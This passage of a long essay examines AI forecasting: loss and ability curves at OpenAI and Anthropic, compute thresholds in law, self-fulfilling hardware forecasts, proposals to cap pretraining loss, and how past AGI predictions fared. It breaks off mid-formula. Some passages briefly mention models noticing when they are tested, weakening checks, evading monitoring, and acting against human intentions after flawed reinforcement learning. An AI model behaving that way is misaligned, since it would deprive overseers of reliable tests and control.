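If loss measured ability well, a sevenfold acceleration should have been obvious in benchmark results. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling in the growth of their ability scores within two to three months. But according to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of that work, nor METR's index shows a break in early 2026.

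In an informal note in December 2026, three METR researchers proposed a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing out more reasoning before they answer. Improving this raises benchmark scores without changing the base model's loss. If OpenAI's gains came mostly from reasoning in 2024 and 2025, and mostly from pretraining in 2026, ability could rise steadily while loss stayed flat and then fell sharply. OpenAI's 2024 models fit the hypothesis well. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the index and GPT-4o scored 127.

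Ivanov estimated this effect for open-weight models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Loss and release date alone explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half the progress (95% interval: 35% to 75%) came from something other than lower loss.

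This makes it hard to agree fully with Pachocki, who describes most other techniques as "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining produces. It also leaves open how much of that half of the progress came from hardware, because reinforcement learning and long reasoning use a lot of compute too.

### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan answered OpenAI with the same kind of data for Anthropic's models. The company used different test data, so only changes within each company's series mean anything. 机器之心 gives these figures from Anthropic's charts, with scores on the company's version of the index:

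| Model | Date | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | September 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Strongest unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's best loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 with Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. From then until November, it fell about twice as fast, at 0.043 a year, a much smaller acceleration than OpenAI's. METR also found the acceleration less clear at Anthropic, and thought this was partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. This supports gw's explanation, since a company that had not stalled would have less to recover.

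Some of Anthropic's acceleration might come from a single step up in model size with Mythos, a new family of models larger than Opus, previously its largest. In a forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's ability scores under several assumptions. If the scores jumped once when Mythos arrived, the later trend is 1.6 to 1.7 times as steep as the earlier one, rather than 1.9 times. Such a jump could come largely from compute. METR did not think training compute explained the acceleration, but Anthropic's redactions prevent outsiders from testing which view is right.

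Neither company published the training compute behind each point on its curve. A larger run, better data or a better algorithm can all lower the loss, and the curve would look the same in each case. The curves are therefore good evidence of when pretraining improved, but almost no evidence of how much of the improvement came from hardware.

### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Anthropic stated that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which comes closer to showing how much hardware contributed. According to 机器之心, Kaplan explained that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in abilities. He even thought that a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run, with no restriction on the pace of its research.

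A comparison with GPT-4 supports Kaplan, at least for these models. GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and came out in 2023, so a Claude model under the limit used at most five times as much. Three years of algorithmic progress at three- to sixfold a year multiplies efficiency by 27 to 216. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for at least 67% to 77% of the growth in effective compute. With the growth rates that Genewein and colleagues use, the share is only 45%. The comparison uses models from two different companies and relies on an outside estimate for GPT-4, but a twofold error would not reverse the result.

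It may not hold for the very largest models. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov noted that "most" does not rule out Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that methods that became available in 2026 would cut this to about 10²⁶. If those guesses are right, Anthropic first reached the new level with more compute and could then repeat it with less.

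A single run's total also leaves out compute that went into other models. dprkay suspects that recent Opus models improved so quickly partly because Anthropic could distil them from Mythos. Such an Opus model would take little compute to train, but only because Anthropic had already trained Mythos.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) at MIT provide the best statistical evidence against Kaplan's view. They fitted scaling laws to 809 models released between 2022 and 2025, with separate terms for a model's release date and its developer. Higher training compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance at the frontier. Shared progress in algorithms and developers' private techniques mattered much more for models behind the frontier.

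The two claims conflict less than they seem. Kaplan describes how one company's models improved over time, up to late 2026, while Mertens and colleagues explain why some models performed better than others up to 2025. Their result also depends on estimates of how much compute each model used. Sam McCandlish of Anthropic says people have usually overestimated the compute behind Claude. If the estimates are too high for models that are strong because of better methods, a regression will tend to attribute gains from those methods to compute. Scale-dependent algorithms would also produce both observations, since only developers with the most compute get the full benefit of the best methods.

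### Compute for experiments

In the same essay, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A laboratory with more chips can test more ideas, and at larger scales, where the benefits of scale-dependent methods become visible. The better algorithms that result reduce the compute needed for the final training run, so comparing only final runs makes this progress appear independent of hardware.

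The answer depends heavily on how much experimental compute contributed to algorithmic progress. Genewein and colleagues' growth rates imply that compute directly supplies 55% of the growth in effective compute and algorithms supply 45%. If growth in experimental compute caused half of the algorithmic progress, compute's total share rises to 77%. Most of that share comes from larger budgets, but the part from cheaper chips rises from about a sixth of all growth to about a quarter. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, experiments are the only source of better algorithms, so compute accounts for all of the growth.

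The record is not enough to determine which of these is closest, because laboratories hired more researchers and bought more chips in the same years. Anthropic's progress nearly doubled in speed while the compute in its training runs grew no faster than before. This would count against the importance of hardware only if the compute that its researchers, human and artificial, used for experiments had not grown faster either.

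## How hardware forecasts influence industry, research and law

The growth in computing described so far came from decisions by chipmakers, investors and governments, many of whom knew the forecasts. If enough people act on a forecast, they can help make it come true or stop it from coming true.

Researchers in the sociology of expectations study how beliefs about a technology's future affect its development. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when investors must keep funding it although nobody has yet shown that it is useful. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, treated expectations as a cause of both investment and people's choices about what to work on.

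One of their co-authors, Harro van Lente, had earlier described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Someone promises that a technology will reach a certain level by a certain date, and others who find this credible spend money on plans that depend on it. Engineers then have to deliver, and any company that falls behind loses customers to those that keep up. A shared forecast can therefore coordinate people who have no agreement with each other. But the effect of any one forecast is hard to isolate because, as van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* points out, science and technology are already full of informal expectations.

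### Moore's law as an industry target

Moore's law is the best example of a hardware forecast influencing industry, because chipmakers wrote their expectations down. To shrink its transistors, a chipmaker needs new printing machines, chemicals and measuring tools from other companies, and each takes years to develop. A common date keeps suppliers from finishing two years early, when they would have nobody to sell to, or two years late, when they would hold everyone up.

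In the 1990s, the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing roadmaps that used Moore's law as their baseline. An international version followed and ran until 2016. For each future generation of chips, the roadmap gave a year, the size of the smallest features and the performance that each type of equipment would need. Its tables used red for requirements that no known manufacturing method could meet, so researchers could see which problems they had to solve and by when.

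According to a blog by the design-software company Cadence, Paolo Gargini, who led the international roadmap for many years, said that fifteen years' warning lets universities and laboratories spend ten years on research before manufacturers and equipment makers turn the result into a product. Going faster, he said, is very expensive and usually fails. Researchers try many approaches, but only one can be chosen, because the whole industry has to adopt it.

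Sarma and colleagues quote Moore's 1996 remark that his law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it did not keep to the predicted pace. The historian Cyrus Mody agrees in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*. According to Penguin's online description of the book, Mody also argues that the industry's needs helped change American science from the 1960s onwards, as corporations did less basic research and universities came under pressure to take part in the market.

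Moore's law was less reliable than its reputation suggests. Mollick (2006) found the praise for it "curiously out of place" given its actual performance. Moore himself lengthened the doubling time from one year to two in 1975, so the industry's progress shaped the law as well as being influenced by it.

Setting a target also can't overcome physical limits. The 2001 edition of the international roadmap projected clock rates of about 29 GHz by 2016. Processors in 2016 ran at about 4 GHz because Dennard scaling had ended, even though the industry still had the same committees, suppliers and incentives.

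A shared forecast can speed up hardware growth where faster growth is physically possible, but it cannot change the amount of hardware that intelligence requires. The premise about hardware growth is the one in the forecasting argument that an industry can most easily make true by believing it. Belief can also help software progress by attracting researchers, but a roadmap committee cannot schedule ideas that nobody has had yet.

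### Legg's forecast and DeepMind

AI never had a roadmap of this kind, so the evidence of forecasts' influence comes from what people wrote and did. In December 2009 Shane Legg, an AI researcher at University College London, reviewed his predictions, as he did each year, in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009). He expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that computing power was unlikely to hold back AGI any longer, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms. More computing power would help with that too, by speeding up the search and letting less efficient algorithms work.

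Legg thought roughly human-level AGI was most likely to arrive in 2025. The mean of his forecast was 2028, and he was 90% confident that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. Carl Shulman objected in the comments that such a narrow range needed an explanation of why other experts disagreed. Legg answered that very few people followed both theoretical neuroscience and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave similar dates. He admitted they were probably a biased sample.

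In 2010 Legg founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Legg said in a 2023 interview that he formed his view of AGI around 2001, after reading a book by Kurzweil. He and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of DeepMind's first investors, through the Singularity Summit, a conference that Kurzweil, Thiel and Yudkowsky's institute had started.

The claim that the forecast caused the founding is only an inference. Someone who expects AGI in 2025 has a much better reason to start an AGI company in 2010 than someone who expects it in 2100. But the post does not mention a company, and it gives as much attention to neuroscience as to computing. Legg might have joined Hassabis even if he had expected AGI in 2040.

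### Compute forecasts and fundraising

OpenAI has given the most direct account of a compute forecast changing an organisation. In a 2024 statement about its dispute with Elon Musk, the company wrote that in early 2017 its founders began calculating how much compute AGI might require. They concluded they would need billions of dollars a year, far more than they thought a nonprofit could raise, and in 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take investment. OpenAI was defending that decision against a lawsuit, so it had a motive to present the decision as unavoidable. However, it gave the same explanation when it announced the new company in 2019, long before the lawsuit.

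Anthropic made a similar case to investors in a 2023 fundraising document obtained by TechCrunch. The company described a planned model that would need about 10²⁵ FLOP and a billion dollars over eighteen months. It predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up. Such a prediction influences investors much as Moore's curve influenced chipmakers, since it suggests that a company that falls behind cannot recover.

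Scaling laws made requests for more compute easier to grant. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, so a company could estimate part of a model's performance before paying to train it. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, AI laboratories, venture capitalists and policymakers were all talking about the success of scaling. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years.

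These documents show that the laboratories used compute forecasts to ask for money, but it is much less clear why investors agreed. By 2023 investors could also see how popular ChatGPT was, and later how fast the laboratories' sales were growing, and either might have been enough to persuade them without the forecasts. Large technology companies were also reacting to each other's spending.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's investment fund is a rare case of money clearly following a forecast. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher extrapolated the growth of effective compute to argue that AGI by 2027 was plausible, and predicted that AI investment could pass $1 trillion a year by then. He then started the fund, which has the same name as the essay. Investment did approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, but a fund of a few billion dollars cannot have caused that. Either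 the essay persuaded much larger investors, which nobody has shown, or Aschenbrenner predicted the trend correctly.

### Forecasts that alter what they predict

Sarma and colleagues at RAND warn decision-makers that optimistic AGI forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring AGI sooner, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment or make people complacent. They do not consider this influence bad in itself, because shared forecasts can also help people plan safety research and regulation. They worry more that forecasters and laboratories belong to the same social networks and have similar incentives, so their errors may be correlated. Legg's small group of like-minded colleagues is an early example.

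This problem affects the conclusions of the RAND review, which rates compute trends, capital investment and the shift towards earlier dates as its three most robust signals. Earlier dates may attract investment that buys more compute, and forecasters may then cite the extra compute to justify earlier dates. If so, the three signals are not fully independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

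A forecast can also turn out wrong because people believed it. For example, a prediction of dangerous AI in 2027 could persuade governments to stop the training runs that would produce it. For this reason the AI Futures group makes its dates conditional on nobody deliberately slowing down.

Some critics think these forecasts exist mainly to serve the industry. In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and scholar Dejan Grba describes a culture of overpromising in which companies exploit the excitement around AI while institutes friendly to them spread speculation about superintelligence. Grba argues that terms such as AGI are so vague that almost any claim can seem plausible, and that speculation about distant dangers draws attention away from the harm present systems do.

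Many forecasts are indeed vague, and a company that needs billions of dollars has a motive to predict AGI soon. But a forecaster with a financial interest can still be correct. Moore worked for a company that sold integrated circuits when he predicted that they would become much cheaper and more complex, and by 1975 their complexity had grown as he projected. Sarma and colleagues count investment as evidence because investors lose money when they are wrong. That argument is stronger when a company spends its own profits than when an executive spends other people's savings.

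A forecaster's motives are a good reason to check their claims against data they do not control. Claims about hardware are fairly easy to check, since outsiders can count chips and photograph data centres, but claims about how close a laboratory is to AGI are much harder.

### Training compute as a legal criterion

Governments began setting legal thresholds for training compute in 2023. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California uses a higher threshold in SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models.

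| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ operations | Report training plans and safety tests to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information, report critical incidents |

SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. GPT-4, trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was one of very few models above the EU AI Act's threshold when negotiators agreed on the law in December 2023.

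Training compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, so the law can apply before a dangerous model exists. Counting operations also avoids the need to define intelligence, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. Performing 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, would take about 70 million hours on an H100 running at 40% of its peak speed, which would cost around $140 million at $2 an hour.

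One objection to compute thresholds is that compute is an imperfect measure of danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in 2025, but a year earlier he had vetoed a bill with the same threshold, partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that laws on advanced AI mostly assumed that abilities come from ever larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning models. The two laws partly address this. SB 53 counts computation used for reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, and the EU Act also counts computation used to generate synthetic training data. Neither counts the computation a model uses when it reasons for longer after release.

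Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that each stage of training turns compute into ability at a different rate, and that reasoning training probably gives more ability per extra operation. Two models with the same total compute can therefore differ greatly in ability, even when every operation is counted.

Better algorithms cause a larger problem. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls three- to sixfold a year, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2023 would take between 5 × 10²³ and 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below both thresholds. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were already below California's threshold.

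The European Commission can designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if its training used less than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's law gives no such power, but it requires a state department to recommend changes to the definitions every year.

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall depends on which models lawmakers want to cover. They have to lower it three- to sixfold a year, as algorithms improve, to catch every model with a certain dangerous ability, but raise it four- or fivefold a year, as the largest training runs grow, to cover only the few most advanced models. A fixed threshold does neither for long, because it misses efficient models that have the dangerous ability and covers more and more models that no longer lead the field.

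### Proposals to limit loss instead

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a measure that accounts for better algorithms. He wanted developers to agree on "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone. His example was a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. He expected the main existing methods of checking models to work less well as losses fell, while models became better at noticing when they were being tested. He published OpenAI's losses to start the discussion, although this gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position.

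A more efficient algorithm lowers the loss a model reaches with the same compute, so developers could use one to get around a limit on compute but not a limit on loss. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee who thought loss was a much better basis than compute for this reason. Pachocki did not specify a limit. If it were 0.70, the loss at which he expected further transformative abilities to begin, OpenAI's best unreleased model would have been about eleven weeks from reaching it at the 2026 rate of improvement.

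Pachocki himself named four difficulties, including that loss is hard to compare between laboratories. Davidmanheim (2026) explained in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but…* that Anthropic cuts text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 750, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, their losses per token are 0.75 and 0.50. Comparing loss per token would therefore make Anthropic appear much closer to the limit than it is. Several OpenAI employees replied that this was easy to adjust for, and they are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the difference.

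Cheating is harder to prevent. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model assigns zero probability to any token containing that letter, so the first Z in the test makes its loss infinite. An auditor would notice this trick at once, but subtler ones probably exist, and some honest changes to training would also make the loss look worse.

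Twelve days after Pachocki's post, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of loss as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports them in detail:

1. Loss ignores reinforcement learning. A limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.
2. A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong, at almost no cost.
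3. Companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks more likely to make models act against human intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan therefore proposed also tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He thought these measures could support Dario Amodei's proposal that a company wait for a period after training a new model before using internal models capable of advancing the frontier to develop stronger AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested reporting AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and the allocation of compute.

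These measures cover things that loss does not, but they are much less precise. A company can count its tokens exactly, while estimates of how much AI speeds up research differ severalfold. The measures also rely on information that only the laboratories have.

All of these limits could also create an overhang. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. If algorithms kept improving three- to sixfold a year, a company that ended a one-year pause could apply the whole gain at once. Larsen and colleagues add that someone could steal or leak the unused methods. Reinforcement learning alone might also be enough to build a superhuman AI researcher from existing base models.

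They still support a limit on loss if a reasonable third party enforces it, because it would slow progress and could be a first standard for others to improve. They would like it much more if it were combined with restrictions on algorithmic research. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought perplexity was a poor basis for pacing and preferred caps on compute. A data centre is much harder to hide than a new training method, which gives limits on hardware an advantage over limits on loss or algorithms.

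## How the forecasts have fared and how they can be tested

Investors, companies and lawmakers have acted on these forecasts, so their accuracy matters. Most forecasters made one prediction about hardware and another about when a machine would match or exceed people, and the hardware predictions have done much better. The table scores the two kinds of prediction separately. "Open" means the predicted date or range had not fully passed by December 2026.

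| Forecast | Hardware prediction | Hardware result | Date for AI | AI result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | 10⁹ bits of storage by about 2000 | Right, and early | About 2000, for the five-minute imitation game | Missed by about 24 years |
| Good, 1965 | A billion pulses per second by about 1980 | 5 to 20 years late | Before 2001, for an ultraintelligent machine | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ instructions per second in a $1,000 personal computer by 2030 | Right, at least ten years early | By 2030, if software keeps pace | Open until 2030 |
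| Vinge, 1993 | Computers match the brain in 2002 to 2032 (a workshop's majority view) | Right on most brain estimates | 2005 to 2030, for greater-than-human intelligence | Open until 2030 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ instructions per second for $1,000 in the 2020s | Right, in 2020 | By about 2050, for robots that rival people | Open |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Supercomputers reach 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2004 to 2008 and 10¹⁷ in 2015 to 2024 | Right, in 2005 and 2018 | By 2033, at under 50% | Open |
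| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second for $1,000 in about 2020 | Missed, 30 to 230 times too little | 2029 for the Turing test, 2045 for the singularity | Both open |
| Legg, 2009 | Fastest supercomputer at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030 | Two years late for 10¹⁸, 10²⁰ open | 2025 most likely, 90% range 2018 to 2036 | Range open |
| Cotra, 2020 | A largest training run of about 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 | Right, slightly low | Median of about 2050 | Open |

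Six of the nine hardware predictions came true on time or early. Only two of the AI predictions have passed their final deadlines, and both failed. Three more will reach theirs by the end of 2030: Moravec's from 1988, Vinge's, and Kurzweil's for the Turing test.

Computers reached the memory capacity Turing had forecast early, and the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had about sixteen times that amount. They took much longer to meet his forecast that interrogators would fail to identify the machine at least 30% of the time. In 2024 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people mistook GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute chats. A year later they had interrogators talk to a person and a machine side by side, as Turing had proposed, and the interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time.

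The verdicts on several hardware forecasts depend on a unit that the forecaster left ambiguous. Good's "pulses" could mean operations, which reached a billion per second with the Cray-2, or clock ticks, which did not reach that rate until 2000. Moravec's 1998 forecast came true in 2020 if graphics chips count. Nvidia's RTX 3080, with a list price of $699, offered 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, which Grace treats as equivalent to Moravec's 10¹⁴ instructions per second. If only ordinary processors count, $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of that computing power in 2020. Graphics chips are the fairer measure, since AI runs on them.

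Legg's case is similar. A supercomputer first passed 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on the standard test, which uses 64-bit numbers, in 2022. AI chips use shorter numbers, and with those the 100,000 H100-equivalents in Colossus 1 had a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s in September 2024, five years before his deadline.

In 2020, $1,000 bought about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers, 230 times less than Kurzweil expected. With 8-bit numbers, it bought about 30 times less than he expected. Cotra's figure in the table extends her starting values for 2025 by one year at her growth rates. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is only a quarter higher than hers.

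### AI in late 2026

How plausible the open forecasts look depends on what AI can do now, and its abilities are very uneven. The Epoch Capabilities Index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 in mathematics, but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

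*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length has been doubling every 3.6 months. Most of these tasks have a checkable answer. In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving at this kind of work too. METR rated the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and those of a year earlier clearly below it.

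Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, where she works. None of the models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard for an employee.

The unevenness probably comes from training. Developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tracked four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The fourth gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setup developers have not focused on in training. But its data from before reasoning models cover only about a year, so it could have missed an acceleration.

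A person can therefore look at the same models and call several of the forecasts right or wrong, depending on the target:

| Target | Reached by December 2026? | Effect on the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a five-minute imitation game | Yes, in about 2024 | Turing was 24 years early |
| Completing most well-specified intellectual tasks as well as a skilled person | Largely | Legg's 2025 was about right, and 2050 was much too late |
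| Doing most economically valuable work at human level | No | Legg's most likely year was too early, but his range is open |
| Changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution | No | Cotra's median is open |
| Outperforming people at every task | No | All forecasts with later dates are open |

The third target is the definition of AGI that Sarma and colleagues use. Hong's result is good evidence that AI has not reached this target, because computer-based research should be among the easier kinds of work to automate. However, her test covers only one small organisation.

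Forecasts can differ even when the definition is fixed. Sarma and colleagues report that framing the same question differently can shift survey respondents' dates by 10 to 15 years. The remaining distance to AGI is also hard to measure. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does, so a small change in a benchmark score can reflect a large change in ability, or the reverse. The sixteen-point gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra shows that AI improved, but a forecaster cannot extrapolate from it to a date for AGI.

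### Studies of past predictions

Other researchers have checked larger collections of predictions for a shared bias. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that Yudkowsky's institute had collected. Of these, 95 included a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint of any range.

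Armstrong and Sotala found that the most common prediction was that AI would arrive 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell in this range, as did 13 of the other 33 (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A date about twenty years away is convenient because it is near enough to make the work seem important but too distant to be refuted soon. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and that new predictions looked just like failed ones.

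The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column for whether a prediction relied on expert authority, so Kurzweil, Moravec and Good each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

Armstrong then compared the predictors by occupation:

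| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups clearly differ, although the data are sparse. The difference does not show that AGI researchers know more. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to work on it, so the field probably attracts optimists.

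The clustering is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because a forecast can be twenty years away and correct. A date that keeps changing is a better sign of a problem, since someone who extrapolates a steady hardware trend should name the same year each time, with a shorter wait. Good's dates changed. Muehlhauser's (2016) Open Philanthropy review of old forecasts quotes four of them. In 1959 Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take about 20 years, in 1962 he gave 1978 for the intelligence explosion, in 1965 he expected an ultraintelligent machine within the century, and in 1970 he expected it in about 1994. The wait had grown from 20 years to 24. Moravec's date, however, barely changed between 1988 and 1998.

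Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict AI will arrive at the end of their own lifetimes, just in time to save them from death. Kevin Kelly of *Wired* named the law after Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, and the writer Joel Garreau. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, so they rejected the law. However, they tested a strict version of it, and people could still favour dates within their lifetimes without choosing the last possible moment.

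### Famous failures and forgotten forecasts

Critics often cite the optimism of early AI researchers as a reason to distrust later forecasts. Luke Muehlhauser traced many of these predictions to their original sources and found that some of the best-known ones were misleading. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some jobs, such as operating earth-moving equipment. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder, as predicting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it.

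There was real optimism, mostly between 1956 and 1973, but ordinary researchers were evidently more cautious than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The largest group expected it after 2022, so their prediction has not failed.

Muehlhauser found only three published predictions by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated computing power. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems with commercial uses, so the disappointing commercial results of those systems are poor evidence against hardware-based forecasts of AGI.

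The collections of forecasts are not very diverse. Muehlhauser examined 65 forecasts, drawn largely from the same database that Armstrong and Sotala used. He traced 46 of them to the earliest AI scientists, a close group of futurists from the 1990s, or a single interview series from 2011 and 2012. Any clustering may be partly due to forecasters reading and influencing each other.

Kurzweil is the easiest forecaster to score in bulk, because *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains well over a hundred dated predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct or essentially correct. Outsiders have given him much lower scores. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the book as one of five case studies. Volunteers whom Armstrong recruited judged about half of the 2009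 predictions true and half false. He later asked 34 volunteers to grade 105 statements about 2019, and they judged more than half plainly false.

The scores differ because the predictions are worded loosely and graders have to interpret them. If a prediction says some device will be common, each grader has to decide how many users count as common. Independent graders are more credible than the author, so their lower scores are the better guide. None of the scores is a reliable guide to the accuracy of the forecasts for 2029 or 2045, because a person can be good at predicting gadgets without knowing how much computation intelligence needs.

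Armstrong and Sotala had a more general explanation for why some predictions do better. They argued that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning steady work by many people, but bad at predicting insights. Moore's law is the extreme case of grind. A forecaster who argues from Moore's law to AI must therefore show that AI needs no new insight, and Armstrong and Sotala found that many never tried. If AI can supply insights, more of the remaining work may become grind, but the older forecasters did not make that argument.

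### Testing a hardware trend

Hardware trends allow a much stricter test, because many technologies have long price records. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) tested forecasts for 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. They repeatedly chose a past date, forecast later costs using only the data available then, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

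Their basic model treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

**log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + random shock**

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, which is negative if costs fall. The shocks have a typical size of K. A bad year is never automatically made up, so the next forecast starts from the latest cost and not from a line through all the old ones. The typical forecast error is:

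**K × √[(m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)]**

Here τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes in the record. The τ term inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate. The τ² ÷ m term comes from error in the estimated drift, which grows with every year of the forecast and shrinks with a longer record. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well.

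For transistors, μ was −0.50 and K was 0.24, based on 37 yearly changes. Over 20 years, the model predicts that the logarithm will fall by 10, which means that cost falls about 22,000-fold. The typical error is:

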